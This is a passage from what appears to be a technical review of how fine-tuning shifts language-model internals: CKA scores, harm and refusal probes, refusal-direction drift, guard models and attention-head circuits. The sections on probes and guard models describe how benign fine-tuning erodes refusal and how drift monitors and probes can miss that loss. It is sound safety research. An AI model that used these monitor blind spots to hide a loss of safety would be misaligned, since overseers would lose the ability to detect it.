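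*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found a similar gap using cosine similarity, a simpler measure than CKA. Chopra trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small, already instruction-tuned model, on four tasks. The cosine similarity between activations before and after training stayed at 0.96 or higher in all three layers measured. Chopra then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary of directions. Measured on those features, similarity fell as low as 0.557. Some of the fall may come from the dictionary, which fits the original model and may fit the trained one less well. Even so, a similarity of 0.96 between raw activations leaves room for a lot of change in the features.

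### Low scores without a change of role

A low score does not show that roles have changed, either. Take the two neurons before the swap, and suppose training multiplies neuron 3's row of $W_{\text{up}}$ by ten and divides its column of $W_{\text{down}}$ by ten. As with the doubling and halving in the previous section, the neuron's contribution stays the same, but CKA on the neurons drops to 0.71. In a layer of ten uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, the same rescaling lowers it to 0.34.

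Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, cites a 2023 result by Davari and colleagues that researchers can manipulate CKA values without substantially changing what a network does. Billa therefore checks CKA against Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Both measures ignore rotations, so neither shows what happens to individual neurons.

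Centring can also produce a score near zero by accident. In *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) compute CKA between each layer's input and output, and train the layers where the two differ most. In models like BERT, they use the activations at a special first token that is the same in every text. Before the first layer, this token's vector is therefore identical for every input, and subtracting the average leaves a matrix of zeros. CKA is then zero divided by zero, but in practice the score came out near 0, which made the first layer look like the most important one to train. They excluded that layer, and found that including it changed average performance by less than 0.2 percentage points.

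The artefact could be worse in a left-to-right model, where the first token receives no information from later ones. If every prompt starts with the same token, that token's state is identical across prompts at every layer, so a comparison at that position would be meaningless.

Using CKA to choose which layers to train gave mixed results in these experiments, which covered ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. On RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, it beat training the middle six layers by 0.2 points. On Mistral-7B, it scored 7.6 points higher on one coding test, but on Gemma-7B, training the middle layers did better in five of eight comparisons.

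### The late-layer pattern

The claim that fine-tuning mainly changes the upper layers goes back to studies of BERT, an early transformer whose smaller version has 12 layers. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and parsing the grammar of a sentence. They compared models using representational similarity analysis, an older method related to CKA. For each model, they made a table of the cosine similarities between every pair of 5,000 tokens, then correlated the two tables. Like CKA, this method ignores the order of the neurons.

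The lowest layers barely changed on any task, but how far down the larger changes reached varied by task. On sentence inference, the second-to-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 to the original. The question-answering model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply, while the parser diverged from layer 4 or 5. Freezing layers from the bottom up gave consistent results. Sentence inference accuracy held until the freeze reached the last two layers. Question-answering performance fell once three or fewer layers could change, and parsing performance fell with fewer layers frozen.

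The size of the change also depended on the test inputs. The models for sentence inference and question answering changed much more on examples from their own task than on sentences from Wikipedia. Someone who compares a safety-trained model with its predecessor on everyday text could likewise underestimate how much it changed on harmful requests.

Merchant and colleagues pointed out that the upper layers may change most simply because they get the largest updates. Training computes gradients backwards from the output, and they can shrink before they reach the lower layers.

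### Testing whether gradient size explains it

Billa tested this explanation directly in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each run, Billa measured the change at seven depths and fitted a line through the results. A positive slope means the change grows towards the output. Under standard training, 189 of 190 runs had a positive slope, and the remaining run had a slope close to zero.

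In the control condition, Billa rescaled each layer's weight update after every step to one thousandth of the size of the layer's weights. This preserved the direction of the updates but stopped the upper layers from getting larger ones. If update size fully explained the slope, the slope should vanish. The table gives the results for next-token prediction, which is also the loss in supervised fine-tuning.

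| Model | Blocks | Slope, standard training | Slope, equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | sequential | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| OPT-1.3B | sequential | 0.18 to 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-160M | parallel | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Pythia-1.4B | parallel | 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.27 |

For OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B, the standard slope is the range across all sizes in the family. In a sequential block, the feed-forward part reads the residual stream after attention has added to it, while in a parallel block both parts read the same state. The slope remained in the small models with sequential blocks and weakened or vanished in those with parallel blocks. At around 1.3 billion parameters, it remained in both and was steeper in the parallel model.

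Gradient size seems to explain the late-layer pattern fully in one of these models, partly in others and not at all in the rest. Each equal-update result comes from a single run, which is weak evidence for a rule about architecture or scale. The control also equalises the size of weight changes but not their effect on the output.

The models also differ in how concentrated the change is. By CKA, the final layer accounts for 98% of the total change in GPT-2 and all of it in OPT, but only 47% in Pythia and 41% in BERT. The OPT figure is probably not literally true, because a few directions with very high variance could mask changes in earlier layers. None of Billa's runs involved instruction tuning or preference learning.

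### How much two runs differ by chance

Upper layers might also turn out differently from one run to the next, whatever the training is for. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, measured this while adapting a 22-layer relative of BERT to French medical text. One version learned by filling in hidden words throughout. Another spent most of the training predicting the next word, then went back to filling in hidden words. The second version averaged a higher F1 score on medical tasks, 61.6 against 58.9.

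After training, the two versions differed by 0.565, measured as 1 minus CKA. Two runs of the first version, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds, differed by 0.497. Without that control, nearly all of the difference between versions could have been mistaken for an effect of the training objective.

Comparing the models layer by layer showed a difference that was not visible in the average. In the middle and upper layers, where the raw differences were large, changing the objective had about as much effect as changing the seed. In the lowest eight layers, it had 5 to 44 times as much. Freezing those eight layers during next-word training cut the score to 59.3, close to that of the model that skipped this training, while freezing seven middle layers left it at 61.2. The lowest layers therefore mattered more to the score than the middle ones, even though they had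 changed less.

Copying layers from the better model into the other one gave a different result again. On the task with the largest gap, copying the low layers made performance slightly worse, while copying the middle layers recovered 35% of the gap. The low layers had to change during training for the benefit to appear, but copying them alone afterwards did not transfer it. This experiment used continued pretraining of a small model, not alignment, but it suggests that analyzing a finished model may not show which layers need to change during training.

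A seed control is also different from the noise floor for role maps. Repeating CKA on one checkpoint with the same inputs gives the same score, so measuring how much of the change is incidental requires a second training run with a different seed.

### Change and causal importance

The task fine-tuning experiments of Li, Sen and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between how much a layer changes and how important it is. The layers that changed most were often not the important ones. They used GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, with two datasets for each of the three tasks, and recorded three things for each layer.

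- **Change in representation.** They computed CKA between the hidden states before and after training. The largest changes came in roughly the last tenth of the layers, in every model and on every task.
- **Change in attention.** For each head, they computed the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between its attention weights before and after training. They then averaged over the heads in a layer. The results had no common shape, and the layers that changed most varied with the model and the task.
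- **Causal importance.** They ran edge attribution patching on the fine-tuned model, kept the 400 highest-scoring edges, and added up the scores in each layer. Those 400 edges alone preserved at least 90% of the model's performance.

Importance was concentrated in fewer layers than attention change was. On a scale where 1 means an even spread across layers, importance scored between 0.40 and 0.74, consistently below attention change. Li, Sen and colleagues call the link between change and importance weak, but they give no correlation coefficient, and attribution patching makes large errors, so it is unclear how closely the two are related.

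The average attention divergence also differed between models, at roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and below 1 in Llama-2-7B. The paper suggests that larger models have richer features to reuse and so need to change less. But on most of the datasets the larger model trained for fewer passes through the data, which could also explain the difference.

Training on one task usually hurt performance on a second, unrelated task, and the damage tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more of their important components. To test whether they could protect the second task, Li, Sen and colleagues froze the shared components in two of the models and trained only the other components. Performance on the second task was between 2% and 84% better than with ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations they tried.

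This is some of the better evidence that freezing the components on a map can protect an ability. By contrast, in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, freezing safety-critical parts did not reliably preserve refusal. But the experiment did not include a comparison with freezing an equal number of random components, which would also limit how much the model could change. The results also omit performance on the first task, so the freeze may have protected the old ability partly by interfering with learning the new one.

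### Where alignment training changes a model

Two papers from 2026 studied training closer to alignment and seem to disagree about which layers it affects most. In *SPINAL*, Das, Saha and colleagues report that DPO mainly reshapes the top layers. Chopra, whose four tasks included refusing harmful requests, concludes that safety training disproportionately affects early layers.

| | Das and colleagues | Chopra |
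|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Unaligned checkpoints from five model families | Gemma 3 1B, already instruction-tuned |
| Training | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 harmful requests |
| Depth covered | All layers, but the summary score uses only the last ten | Layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26 |
| Measure | Spread of activations, and shifts in prediction between layers | Features that switch on or off |
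| Main claim | Change concentrates in the top layers | Safety training acts unusually early |

Das and colleagues use two measures other than CKA. The first is an exponent for how quickly a layer's variation falls off from its strongest direction to its weakest. For the second, they pass each layer's state through the model's output matrix, as if it were the last layer, and measure how much the next-token prediction changes from one layer to the next. In DPO-trained models, the exponent rises over roughly layers 21 to 30, while the changes in prediction get smaller.

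The summary score covers only the last ten layers, so it cannot support the claim about where the change occurs. The layer-by-layer curves are better evidence. In a comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, the exponent changed most in the late layers. This comparison is unusually relevant because it covers the whole of alignment from a base model. However, the paper defines the exponent in two ways that are reciprocals of each other, so it is unclear whether a rise means that activations became more or less concentrated.

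Das and colleagues also replaced the top ten layers of Phi-2 with random ones, and the score fell from 0.779 to 0.312. But replacing those layers would disrupt almost anything measured in them, whether or not alignment had changed the originals.

Gradient size could explain some of the pattern here too. The last ten of the model's 30 layers received between 56% and 64% of the total squared gradient during DPO, compared with a third if it had been split evenly. The optimiser rescales gradients, so these shares differ from shares of the weight change. Rerunning DPO with Billa's equal updates would show how much of the late-layer change remains.

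Chopra's own similarity figures also show that the late layers changed most. After safety training, feature similarity was 0.898 at layer 7, 0.883 at layer 13 and 0.707 at layer 22. Safety training changed layer 7 no more than training on mathematics (similarity 0.894) or sentence inference (0.874) did.

The claim about early layers is based on a different count. Chopra found the main directions in which training had moved the activations, shifted the original activations along each one, and counted how many features switched on or off. A direction was anomalous if its count was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the layer's average. Safety training had three anomalous directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. No other task had more than one at layer 7.

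Those three directions may be an artefact of the procedure. Chopra kept only enough directions to explain 90% of the change, and at layer 7 the first one already explained 89%. If only three were kept, none could have passed the threshold, because the largest of three numbers can be at most 1.41 standard deviations above their average. When no direction passes, the procedure selects the top five, so it would have selected all three.

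## Probes and refusal directions: whether information stays readable and stays in use

CKA compares everything a layer represents, so it can miss the loss of a single property that a safety method depends on. A probe, usually a linear classifier trained on one layer's activations, tests for one property, such as whether a request is harmful. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the property is readable at that layer. Some role maps come directly from probes, including the one that Behrouzi and colleagues use to choose safety neurons. Such a map stays useful only if the layer keeps the information in the same form and the rest of the model keeps using it.

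### Reused and retrained probes

After fine-tuning, a researcher can apply the old probe unchanged or train a new one on the new activations, and the old probe can fail where the new one succeeds. In the CKA example, the door-code assistant's neurons 3 and 5 swapped roles. Before the swap, neuron 3 was at 2 on requests for the door code and at 0 on everything else, so a probe could classify an input as a code request if neuron 3 was above 1. After the swap, neuron 3 responds to French, so the old probe is right about the French code request and the ordinary English question but wrong about the other two inputs, which is no better than guessing. A new probe reads neuron 5 instead and gets all four right.

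| Reused probe | Retrained probe | What has persisted |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The information, in roughly the same encoding |
| Fails | Works | The information, in a different encoding |
| Fails | Fails | Nothing that this kind of probe can detect |

A method that fixes a probe or a direction before training works only if the model keeps encoding the information in the same way. A retrained probe can't show whether it does, because the probe can score equally well on the old encoding and on a new one. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used harm probes as a training signal, and the model became less harmful only when the researchers kept updating the probes. However, training against a probe puts far more pressure on the encoding than ordinary fine-tuning does.

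### Control tasks, and information that nothing uses

A high score can also come from the probe itself, because a flexible classifier can learn arbitrary rules from activations with thousands of dimensions. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this with a control task. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, then trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The labels are random, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

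Suppose every prompt to the door-code assistant names one of 50 flats. The engineer assigns each flat the label A or B at random, and a probe predicts these labels with 90% accuracy on new prompts about the same flats. If a harm probe of the same type scores 95%, its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is only 5 points. To compare two checkpoints, the engineer would have to run the random-label control on both, since fine-tuning may change how easily a probe can memorise each flat's label.

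Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. Information can stay readable without affecting the output, as with the neuron whose output weights became zero during training, so testing for use requires an intervention. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore measures how much refusal drops at each checkpoint when the researchers remove the refusal direction from the residual stream. It also measures the direction's length before normalising and its angle to the original direction, which describe the direction but don't test its causal role.

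### Early studies of BERT

The first probing studies of fine-tuning used BERT and similar models, fine-tuned on ordinary language tasks. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-Level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Mosbach et al., 2020) probed BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT for properties of whole sentences, such as whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Fine-tuning changed some probe accuracies substantially, but the size and sign of the change varied with the model, the training task and the property. Fine-tuning rarely improved accuracy more than combining the original model's token vectors in a better way did. A change in probe accuracy can therefore reflect which token vectors hold the information rather than whether the model has it.

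Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How Transfer Learning Impacts Linguistic Knowledge in Deep NLP Models*, probed individual neurons and layers in BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Linguistic information was spread through the network before fine-tuning and concentrated in the lower layers afterwards, more so in RoBERTa and XLNet than in BERT. This is a problem for role maps because a list of "grammar neurons" made before fine-tuning would include upper-layer neurons that a list made afterwards would leave out.

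More reassuringly, Zhou and Srikumar (2022) found in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* that fine-tuning pushed examples with different labels further apart but largely preserved the original spatial arrangement of the data. The two findings are compatible because, as the CKA example showed, a layer can keep its arrangement of inputs while individual neurons change roles. All three studies fitted new probes to the fine-tuned models, so none tested whether a probe fitted before fine-tuning would still work.

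### Reusing a harm probe after alignment

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran that test for harmful requests. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to the developer's instruction-tuned version, so the test covers alignment training, the most relevant kind here. The prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". The score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance.

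| Model | Base probe on base model | Same probe on aligned model | New probe on aligned model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17° |

The reused probes did about as well on the aligned models as on the base models. New probes scored 0.010 to 0.027 higher than the reused ones on the aligned models, so alignment had changed the encoding a little. Comparing the reused probes only with their original scores would have missed this change, because harmful prompts were slightly easier to identify in the aligned models.

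The last column is the angle by which the "safety direction", from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, turned between the two models. A turn of 30° weakens a probe only slightly. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve and rotation is the only change, the probe keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the classes, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 to about 0.90. Tsatsos also tested four models that DeepSeek had made by training the same base models on a stronger model's written reasoning. Their safety directions turned by 30° to 35°, yet the reused probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than expected from the angle alone. Part of the rotation is probably in directions that don't affect the probe's scores.

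Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". These turned by similar amounts under the DeepSeek training, so the rotation was not specific to safety. A researcher can therefore learn little from the size of a rotation without also knowing how far unrelated directions turned.

It is less clear what the probes detect. On XSTest they easily beat a text-only classifier, which had an AUC of 0.728. On a second set of prompts from other sources, the base-model probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier, and they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Part of what survived alignment was therefore sensitivity to alarming language. Tsatsos also didn't measure the models' behaviour, so the results show that a harm encoding persists through alignment but not that refusal depends on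 it.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, probed for behaviour as well as for harm. They took two aligned models, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, and fine-tuned both with LoRA on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. The data contained nothing harmful, but both models became more willing to answer harmful requests.

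At each layer, they trained two linear probes before fine-tuning and two new ones afterwards. The harm-recognition probe separated 300 harmful prompts from 300 ordinary instructions. The refuse-or-comply probe used only the 300 harmful prompts, each labelled by whether the model being probed refused or complied.

| | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 10.0% | 20.3% | 13.3% | 25.3% |
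| Harm-recognition accuracy | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.986 |
| Refuse-or-comply accuracy | Above baseline in some layers | At baseline in every layer | Above baseline in some layers | At baseline in every layer |

The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing refusal, the more common behaviour. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognised harmful requests but no longer acted on this. They say in their introduction that refusal dropped to chance, but this overstates the change, since the models still refused roughly 80% and 75% of the requests.

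The researchers retrained both probes, so the stable score of 0.98 shows that information about harm persisted, but not that its encoding stayed the same. The score may be only weak evidence that the model recognizes harm, because the harmful prompts and ordinary instructions came from different datasets and probably differed in vocabulary. A probe that detected suspicious words would also stay near 0.98, since fine-tuning doesn't change the words in the prompt. The study didn't include a text-only classifier to test this.

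The collapse of the other probe is harder to interpret because the signal that collapsed was small, at least at layer 18, the first layer where the probe beat its baseline. Before training, the 3B model complied with only 26 of the 300 prompts in the probe's dataset, so always guessing "refuse" was right about 91% of the time. At layer 18, the probe scored 0.923 against a baseline of 0.917, a difference of about two prompts.

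Accuracy can also stay at baseline when the activations still predict behaviour. After fine-tuning, the 3B model wrote out its reasoning before answering 46% of the harmful prompts. It gave a harmful answer to 41.7% of those prompts, but to only 1.9% of the rest. A probe that perfectly identified which prompts would trigger written reasoning would still score exactly at baseline, because refusal is the more likely outcome in both groups and the probe would predict it every time. The same holds for the 7B model, where the figures are 39.2% and 4.2%, and AUC would have detected the difference in risk in both models.

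The probe also read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. If fine-tuning taught the model to decide whether to refuse while reasoning, the decision may have moved to a later token instead of disappearing. The 14-billion-parameter version fits this explanation. It almost never wrote out its reasoning after the same kind of training, and its refuse-or-comply probe improved from a peak of 0.95 to 0.97. But it also didn't become less safe, so there was no failure for the probe to detect. Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B didn't give more harmful answers after similar training either.

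### What makes a layer "the safety layer"

These results leave at least three candidates for the title: the layers where a probe can detect harm, the layers where a probe can predict refusal, and the layers whose activations change most on harmful prompts. These may be different layers. The residual stream carries information forward, so once an early layer has written "this is harmful" into it, a probe can read that at many later layers that didn't help compute it. A probe's success at a layer shows that the information is present there, but earlier layers may have computed it and the layers that use it may come later.

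Zhu and colleagues chose what they call safety-decision layers by dividing the CKA distance (1 minus CKA) on harmful prompts by the distance on harmless ones. The ratio peaked in layers 20 to 26 of 36 in the 3B model and layers 15 to 19 of 28 in the 7B model. They then repeated the fine-tuning, penalizing any movement in those layers along a safety direction extracted beforehand by contrasting refusals with compliant answers. Because it was extracted beforehand, the direction served as a fixed role map.

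In the 7B model, the penalty reduced harmful answers from 25.3% to 11.3%, slightly below the original level. In the 3B model, it removed nearly all the movement in the chosen layers, but harmful answers fell only from 20.3% to 18.7%, and activations in the layers above still shifted about as much as before. When the researchers penalised only layers 20 and 21, movement in the next five layers grew 2.8-fold. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 brought harmful answers back down to 10.0%.

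If those differences are reliable, the 3B model has no compact safety layer to protect, because training can cause the same loss of refusal through neighbouring layers. However, the results varied erratically with the strength of the penalty. With all 14 layers covered, penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 gave harmful-answer rates of 10.3%, 18.0% and 10.0%. That 8-point variation is almost as large as the gap between penalising seven layers and penalising 14, so separating the two effects would require repeated runs.

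### How far refusal directions turn

Researchers usually find a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful prompts. They then compare the directions from two checkpoints by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Recomputing the direction at each checkpoint is like retraining a probe, except that the angle between the directions also shows how much the encoding has changed.

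The term "refusal direction" can mislead when one checkpoint is a base model. A base model that answers most harmful requests can still distinguish them internally from harmless ones, so the difference between its average activations on the two sets represents harm more than refusal. Some of the apparent drift during alignment may come from comparing harm in the base model with refusal in the aligned one.

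In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) measured how refusal directions change when base models undergo alignment training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with ordinary SFT, with SFT on answers that first explain the safety decision, and with ORPO, a form of preference optimisation. Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the resulting directions also differed from one another. In the late layers of Gemma, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72.

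In all three models, ordinary SFT and ORPO ended up closer to each other than to SFT with explanations. The similarity is more striking because ORPO, which needs pairs of answers, used a different set of prompts. For a role map, the direction to protect therefore depends partly on the training method and could not have been found by measuring the base model alone.

Later fine-tuning of aligned models also moves the refusal direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) recomputed the direction at checkpoints during instruction tuning of three models. It drifted gradually, fastest early on, and had shifted markedly after one pass through the data. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared the refusal directions of fine-tuned models with those of the instruction-tuned models they came from. At one middle layer, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among versions of a 1-billion-parameter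 Llama model, and from 0.71 to 0.98 among versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The same starting model can therefore keep its refusal direction or almost entirely lose it, depending on the fine-tuning.

The cosine was only weakly related to how much safety the models lost, and a value near 1 did not guarantee a small loss. This would be expected if a direction can persist while later layers stop responding to it. A direction can also rotate without reducing safety if the later layers change to match.

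### RefusalGuard's measure of drift

Refusal may depend on several directions at once. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, therefore track a subspace spanned by $k$ perpendicular unit vectors. They extract one set, $B_0$, from the aligned model and another, $B_t$, from a later checkpoint, and define drift as

$$\text{Drift}(B_0, B_t) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\,\|B_0^\top B_t\|_*$$

The $k \times k$ matrix $B_0^\top B_t$ contains the cosines between the old and new directions. Its nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of its singular values, which are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces after the axes within each subspace are rotated to match the other's as closely as possible. Dividing by $k$ gives the average of these cosines.

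With one direction, the formula reduces to 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine, so a cosine of 0.8 gives a drift of 0.2. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, which gives a drift of about 0.99.

With four directions, different changes can produce the same drift score. If three stay in place and training replaces the fourth with a direction perpendicular to all four originals, drift is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. If the whole subspace turns so that all four angles are 41°, drift is also 0.25. The first change might remove a distinct part of refusal, whereas every part might still be recognisable after the second. If two directions inside the subspace trade roles, drift is 0, because the subspace is the same. Similarly, CKA does not change when two neurons trade roles.

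Asif and Amiri followed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an aligned model, through 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. They compared standard fine-tuning with their own method, which penalises changes inside the original refusal subspace. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer.

| Step | Drift, standard | Attack success, standard | Drift, RefusalGuard | Attack success, RefusalGuard |
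|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 7% | 0.00 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 11% | 0.03 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.13 | 17% | 0.05 | 9% |
| 400 | 0.19 | 23% | 0.07 | 10% |
| 700 | 0.25 | 31% | 0.09 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 41% | 0.11 | 12% |

Under standard fine-tuning, drift grew by 0.07 in the first 100 steps but by about 0.02 per 100 steps after step 400. The fast early drift matches *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, but drift never stopped, so remeasuring the subspace once would not have been enough. Drift ended at 0.31, which means an average cosine of 0.69. Across the 32-layer model, drift was 0.21 at layer 8, peaked at 0.31 at layer 16 and fell to 0.22 at layer 24. This mid-layer peak differs from the late-layer pattern in most CKA studies.

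The drift at step 0 is zero because it compares the original subspace with itself, so it can't serve as a noise floor. Asif and Amiri don't report how much the subspace changes when they extract it twice from the same checkpoint. If repeated extraction gave an average cosine of 0.9, it would produce a drift of 0.1 without any training. The final drift of 0.11 under RefusalGuard would then be almost indistinguishable from noise, while the 0.31 would still be well above it.

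"Standard fine-tuning" also seems to mean ReFT here, a method that freezes all the model's weights and trains small added modules to edit its activations. The final figures are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for ReFT. If so, the refusal subspace moved by 0.31 although none of the model's original weights changed. This would show that freezing weights guarantees little about roles, but it wouldn't measure how fast roles drift when training changes the weights.

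Drift and attack success rose together, and stronger penalties lowered both. This supports a causal link but doesn't establish one, because any penalty that holds activations close to their original values might also preserve refusal. Penalising an equally large random subspace would test whether the effect is specific to the refusal subspace.

### Guard models: geometry and behaviour come apart

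Guard models are classifiers that screen requests before they reach another model. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless instructions. They extracted a 32-dimensional safety subspace at several layers before training, then measured drift as the average distance that activations moved within that fixed subspace. Unlike RefusalGuard's measure, this one has no upper limit and depends on the scale of the activations.

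Drift was small about halfway up the models and concentrated in the layers from 65% of the depth upward. Activations tend to be larger near the output, so a raw distance can exaggerate drift in late layers. The researchers also didn't measure the lower layers. The table gives the results at the last layer. Separation is the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations, divided by the spread within the two classes.

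| | Granite Guardian | LlamaGuard-3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 48.6 | 46.0 | 17.2 |
| CKA with the original | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Separation | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| Refusals | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |

The table gives little support for Hossain and colleagues' argument that CKA and separation predict safety better than drift does. LlamaGuard-3 and WildGuard had the same CKA score, but LlamaGuard-3 refused more often after its separation fell, while WildGuard refused less often after its separation rose slightly.

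Granite Guardian is the only model in which geometry and behaviour clearly collapsed together, and that result may be an artefact. Its separation, CKA and cosine similarity to the original activations were all exactly 0.00, and none of its answers refused or complied. All three measures would be zero if the fine-tuned model's activations were all recorded as zero, which could happen after a numerical failure.

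The refusal rates are weak evidence as well. They come from keyword matching on 20 prompts, so WildGuard's fall from 35% to 5% is a change of six prompts. Keyword matching also works poorly for guard models, because they normally output a verdict on a request rather than an apology. Even before fine-tuning, keyword matching classified 90% of LlamaGuard-3's outputs as neither refusal nor compliance.

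There is stronger evidence for WildGuard's decline. On four benchmarks of harmful prompts, with a different model as the judge, its attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. The distance between its average harmful and harmless activations fell from 11.0 to 7.9, but the two classes remained about as separable as before relative to their spread, so a monitor that tracked only this relative separation would have missed the loss of safety.

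## Circuits: whether the same heads do the same work after fine-tuning

A refusal direction can show that a model depends on some piece of information, but not which components produce it. Circuit analysis traces a behaviour to particular attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning is the most direct test of whether components keep their roles. The two most detailed comparisons had different results. In one, the model already had the skill being studied, and the same heads kept the same roles. The other studied arithmetic, which the model did badly before fine-tuning, and many of the connections between components changed. Which case alignment resembles depends partly on whether base models can already refuse.

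### Seventy-two heads that track boxes

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a puzzle in which the model reads that the apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q and so on for seven boxes, and then has to complete "Box F contains the". Llama-7B, a base model, is right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for picking one of the seven objects at random.

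The study compared the base model with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations shared by chatbot users, Goat-7B on arithmetic with LoRA, and FLoat-7B on the same arithmetic with all weights trainable. None of this training involved box puzzles, but the arithmetic training raised accuracy on them to 82%.

In the base model, path patching produced 90 candidate heads, and dropping those that contributed less than 1% left 72. (A head at two token positions counts twice.) The researchers then tested the same list of heads in the fine-tuned models. They replaced the output of every head not on the list with its average, left the feed-forward blocks unchanged, and measured how much accuracy remained.

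| Model | Fine-tuning | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads only | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 88% |

Random sets of heads with the same size and layout scored 0.01 or less, far below the 0.14 expected from guessing, so averaging out the wrong heads stops the model from naming any of the objects. The 72 heads clearly matter in all four models, but it is easy to outscore random sets that break the model.

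In the table, Goat's accuracy rose by 16 points overall but by only 7 points with just the 72 old heads active, so more than half of the gain needed heads that were not on the map. Vicuna is the closest of the three to an aligned model, and the original map fit it best. But conversation training had barely changed the skill, so there was little reason for the circuit to change.

### Testing what the heads do

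To check whether the heads also kept their functions, Prakash and colleagues divided the 72 heads into four groups. Five read the structure of the sentence, 20 work out the position of the right object, seven pass that position to the end of the prompt, and 40 fetch the object.

They tested these descriptions by swapping activations between prompts. Suppose a prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X, so the answer is "document". A second prompt also has three boxes and asks about the third, which holds a computer. The researchers copy the output of a group of heads from the second prompt into the first. If the heads carry the object, the answer becomes "computer". If they carry its position, the answer becomes "cross", the third object in the first prompt.

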